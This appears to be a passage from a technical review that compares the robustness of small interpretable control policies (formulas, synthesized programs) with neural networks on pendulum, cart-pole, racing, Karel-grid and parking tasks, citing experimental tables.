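The researchers tested recovery by pushing the walker and the hopper along their direction of travel for half a second and measuring how far they got. They changed the swimmer's heading by up to 90 degrees instead. They compared policies from standard training, training in which episodes continue after a fall, and training that also varies the starting state. No policy experienced pushes during training.

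Training from varied starting states was important for the best results. A robot that has practised getting up from many positions has already visited states like those it reaches after a push. The paper also describes the radial-basis policy as more robust, but this experiment mainly varies the training, not the policy.

The modified walker gives a clearer comparison of policy classes, though each class had only three training runs. The radial-basis policy with 500 random features earned the most reward, followed by the network and then the linear policy, which walked less efficiently. This supports the argument that very small policies lack the capacity to handle varied situations. It doesn't show that a network is necessary, since the radial-basis policy did better, but that policy was far too large to read.

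### Formulas that spin the pendulum for ever

The strongest evidence against very small policies comes from the pendulum. Cyranka and colleagues tested formulas and networks after changing how the simulator calculates motion. At each step, the standard simulator updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the angle. A slightly different method, explicit Euler, uses the old velocity to update the angle.

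The choice of integration method changes the simulated physics. With explicit Euler and the usual step of 0.05 seconds, a small free swing gains 3.75% in energy at each step, so its energy roughly doubles every second. The standard method adds no energy over the long run.

The next table gives average returns over 100 episodes. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps in an episode, so the last two columns show half the published returns to make them comparable.

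| Policy | Standard | Explicit Euler | Standard, half step | Explicit Euler, half step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | −149 | −138 | −149 | −139 |
| Network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 | −156 | −145 |
| Formula from 2021 | −150 | −703 | −159 | −497 |
| Formula, tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | −166 | −510 |
| Formula, tuned by gradients | −207 | −604 | −216 | −455 |

The large network did not get worse under any of the changes. The formulas did about as well as before when only the step changed, but much worse with explicit Euler. The network with ten neurons was in between, as it had trouble with explicit Euler at the usual step but not at half the step.

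#### Searching for the worst trajectories

An average can hide a few very bad episodes, so Cyranka and colleagues searched for them directly. They call a trajectory persistent if it stays a set distance away from the goal for the whole episode. Their method has three steps:

1. Use an evolutionary search to find the starting state with the lowest return.
2. Look near the resulting trajectory for a cycle that repeats exactly.
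3. Try to prove that the cycle exists.

The proof is needed because rounding errors could produce a cycle that isn't really there. Suppose the cycle consists of the states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and g is one step of the simulator with the policy in control. Each state must satisfy sₖ₊₁ − g(sₖ) = 0, and the last step must lead back to s₁, apart from full turns of the rod. Together these equations have the form G(x) = 0, where x lists all the states. The computer has an approximate solution x̄ and considers the map

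T(x) = x − A·G(x),

where A is roughly the inverse of the derivative of G. If T moves x̄ by at most Y, and shrinks all distances near x̄ by a factor of Z < 1 or better, exactly one true cycle lies within Y/(1 − Z) of x̄. For example, if Y is 10⁻⁸ and Z is 0.5, the true cycle is within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the approximate one. The computer stores every number as an interval that is certain to contain the exact value, so rounding cannot invalidate the proof.

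For the 2021 formula, they proved that such cycles exist with explicit Euler at the usual step, and with the standard method at steps of 0.01 seconds or less. The second result is more worrying, because shorter steps bring the simulation closer to a real pendulum. In each cycle, the rod keeps rotating over the top forever. With a step of 0.001 seconds, one turn takes 1.87 seconds. One of their own formulas has a cycle even in the standard simulator.

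The form of the formulas helps explain this. In the one printed near the start, the term −2.09 ω cos θ dominates when the rod spins fast. The formula then pushes with nearly full torque through the lower half of the turn, adding about 6.3 joules, and brakes with nearly full torque through the upper half, removing about the same amount. The rod can therefore keep spinning, and a simulator that adds a little energy makes this more likely. The energy rule described earlier, torque = −kEω, brakes all the way round whenever the rod has too much energy, so it should stop such a spin. That policy has only four constants to tune, so the fault comes from the form of these formulas rather than their small size.

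#### How the policies compare at their worst

The next table gives the lowest returns the search found on the pendulum, over 1,000 steps instead of the usual 200.

| Policy | Standard | Explicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | −426 | −401 |
| Network, 10 neurons | −927 | −747 |
| Formula from 2021 | −874 | −5,391 |
| Formula of Cyranka and colleagues | −9,870 | – |

The −9,870 equals −1,000 × π², the score for a rod that hangs motionless for the whole episode. The formula applies no torque in that state, but a small nudge should be enough to start the swing. The other results are mostly in the same order as the averages, although in the standard simulator the 2021 formula's worst episode was slightly better than the ten-neuron network's.

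They repeated the study on a cart-pole that has to swing its pole up. The original simulator for this task uses explicit Euler, and they switched it to the other method. The large network's average return fell only from 383 to 381, while that of a network with 25 neurons fell from 333 to 273 and that of a formula fell from 334 to 220.

The worst single trajectories are less consistent. In this search, the score penalises high speeds and the episode continues even if the cart leaves the track, so a cart that keeps accelerating can get a very large negative score. After the switch, the small network's worst score over 2,000 steps was −2.7 million, compared with −41,000 for the formula and +307 for the large network. When the step was also halved, the worst scores were −396,000 for the large network and −11,000 for the formula. Formulas had more bad trajectories overall, but the large network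 had some too.

Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters. Their evidence comes from two tasks, with one large network on each. They also tuned their formulas for return in a single simulator, so part of the difference in robustness may come from training rather than size. Tuning the same constants across several simulators would test this, and would take little computation because each formula has so few constants.

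### Changing mass and gravity

An engineer is less likely to ask about the simulator's arithmetic than about a pole that is heavier than expected. In *Reliable Policy Iteration*, Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) halved and doubled gravity, the cart's mass and the pole's mass on Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum. They trained new policies for each version of the task, and the training methods they compared generally did about as well as before. The results show that the methods can learn under different physics, but they don't show whether a finished policy can cope with a change.

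They also varied network size on the original tasks, with ten runs for each size. On Cart Pole, where the maximum discounted return is about 99.3, PPO averaged 89.8 with two layers of 8 neurons and 99.3 with two layers of 64. Deep Q-learning averaged 42 with layers of 8 and 75 with layers of 256, and it often lost a good policy it had already found. Some methods therefore train small networks less reliably, which could look like poor robustness in a test with only one or two runs.

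No recent study seems to train a readable policy and an MLP on a classic control task, then change the mass or length without retraining either. The experiment would be simple and inexpensive. The quadrotor that crashed with a linear controller inside its policy shows why simulation results alone would not settle the question.

### Racing programs on unfamiliar tracks

The strongest evidence in favour of small policies comes from the racing study mentioned earlier, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Verma, Murali and colleagues trained a network to drive and then searched for a short program that imitates it. The search considers programs that switch between PID controllers.

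The printed acceleration program reads only two of the 29 sensors. It targets an engine speed of 0.44, on the simulator's scale, if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. In both cases it uses the same three constants to correct any deviation from the target. The neural network has three layers of 600 neurons and some smaller layers.

The programs steered much more smoothly than the networks. On the easier training track, the standard deviation of the steering was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. Because the acceleration program is short, Verma and colleagues could prove that if the last few engine-speed readings differ by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

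They also tested sensor failure by randomly blocking the readings for engine speed and track position, the two that the programs depend on most. The table shows how far each car drove before it crashed.

| Track | Chance of blocking | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier track | 50% | 1,976 m | 21 m |
| Easier track | 90% | 200 m | 17 m |
| Harder track | 50% | 1,477 m | 71 m |
| Harder track | 90% | 287 m | 20 m |

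The programs crashed too, but much later. This is a large difference, especially since the researchers chose sensors that the programs need.

#### The same networks with a more cautious reward

To test whether slower driving explains the programs' success on unfamiliar tracks, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the networks' reward, as described in the previous section. The reward at each step was

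βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5. A car that is pointing straight ahead at d = 0.5 earns 0.5V under the original reward, but nothing under the new one, however fast it drives. Speed therefore pays only when the car is close to the centre.

The table shows lap times in seconds. Networks trained on G-Track-1 also drove on G-Track-2 and E-Road, and those trained on Aalborg also drove on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen.

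| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 61 | 54 | 77 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 100 | crashed at 1,608 m | 108 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 111 | crashed at 1,902 m | 114 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 158 | 109 | 144 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 196 | crashed at 1,688 m | 193 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 199 | crashed at 3,232 m | 166 | 4 of 4 |

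Of the networks that had learned G-Track-1, 76% finished G-Track-2. On the harder group of tracks, the cautious networks drove faster than the programs, so they did not succeed simply by driving slowly.

However, only a third of all 30 networks trained on G-Track-1 could finish G-Track-2. An engineer would notice most of the failures on the training track, but would have to train several networks to find a good one. Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat the test with blocked sensors, so it's unclear whether cautious networks would also do better there.

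They suspect that the programs would lose their advantage too if the search were better at finding programs that drive fast. If they are right, the programs generalise partly because their training does not reach the highest possible return on the training track.

### What the policy observes

A second explanation is that programs usually observe less than networks. Rajabpour and colleagues tested this in Karel, a set of simple tasks in which a robot moves around a grid. Earlier work had trained policies on 8-by-8 or 12-by-12 grids and tested them on 100-by-100 grids. The programs used only the squares around the robot, while one of the networks observed the whole grid.

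Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local information as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action matters because the squares around the robot can look the same whether it is climbing or descending stairs. The table shows average returns on the large grids, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Small network, local view |
|---|---|---|---|
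| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The network did at least as well as the program on every task when it had the local view. A robot that sees only the nearest squares of a maze can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in mazes of any size. A network that observes the whole grid can instead learn routes that work only in small mazes. A more complex network with memory also had a local view but did much worse, so the first network's simpler design probably helped too.

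For an engineer, removing observations that the policy doesn't need may therefore be a better first step than replacing the network.

#### Leaving a tight parking space

The third test was harder for both kinds of policy. A car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The gap is 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test, so the car has to move back and forth more often in the test.

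The programs are small state machines. One drives forward and left until it is within 0.3 units of the car in front, then drives backward and right, and repeats this until it can get out. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 of these programs and 15 neural networks, and tested each policy from 100 starting positions.

| | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
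| Success rate, narrower gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that always succeeded, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that always succeeded, narrower gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The networks had a slightly higher success rate in the narrower gaps, but two of the programs succeeded every time and none of the networks did. An engineer who can train many policies and keep the best would therefore choose a program. Either kind of policy would probably disappoint an engineer who can train only one.

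### Where programs should still win

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should compare programs and networks on tasks that require something hard for networks to learn, such as a stack or a queue. A program uses these lists to keep track of what it still has to do. Their example is a maze with corridors two squares wide, where following a wall no longer works well and the robot has to remember where it has been.

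In one study, a language model proposed Python programs, and a search kept improving the ones that scored best. After 21 rounds, the search produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that uses a queue to explore squares in order of distance from the start. It solved every test maze at the original size of 20 by 20 and at 100 by 100. A neural network with memory succeeded about one time in ten at either size.

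This comparison is less fair than the others because the two policies did not have the same information. The printed program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal and plans its route before the robot moves, while the network apparently received only the squares around the robot. The example shows that a search can find an algorithm that works at any size, but not how well a program would do with the network's limited view. Balancing a pole or swinging up a pendulum doesn't require a list of wall positions, so this advantage may rarely matter in low-dimensional control.
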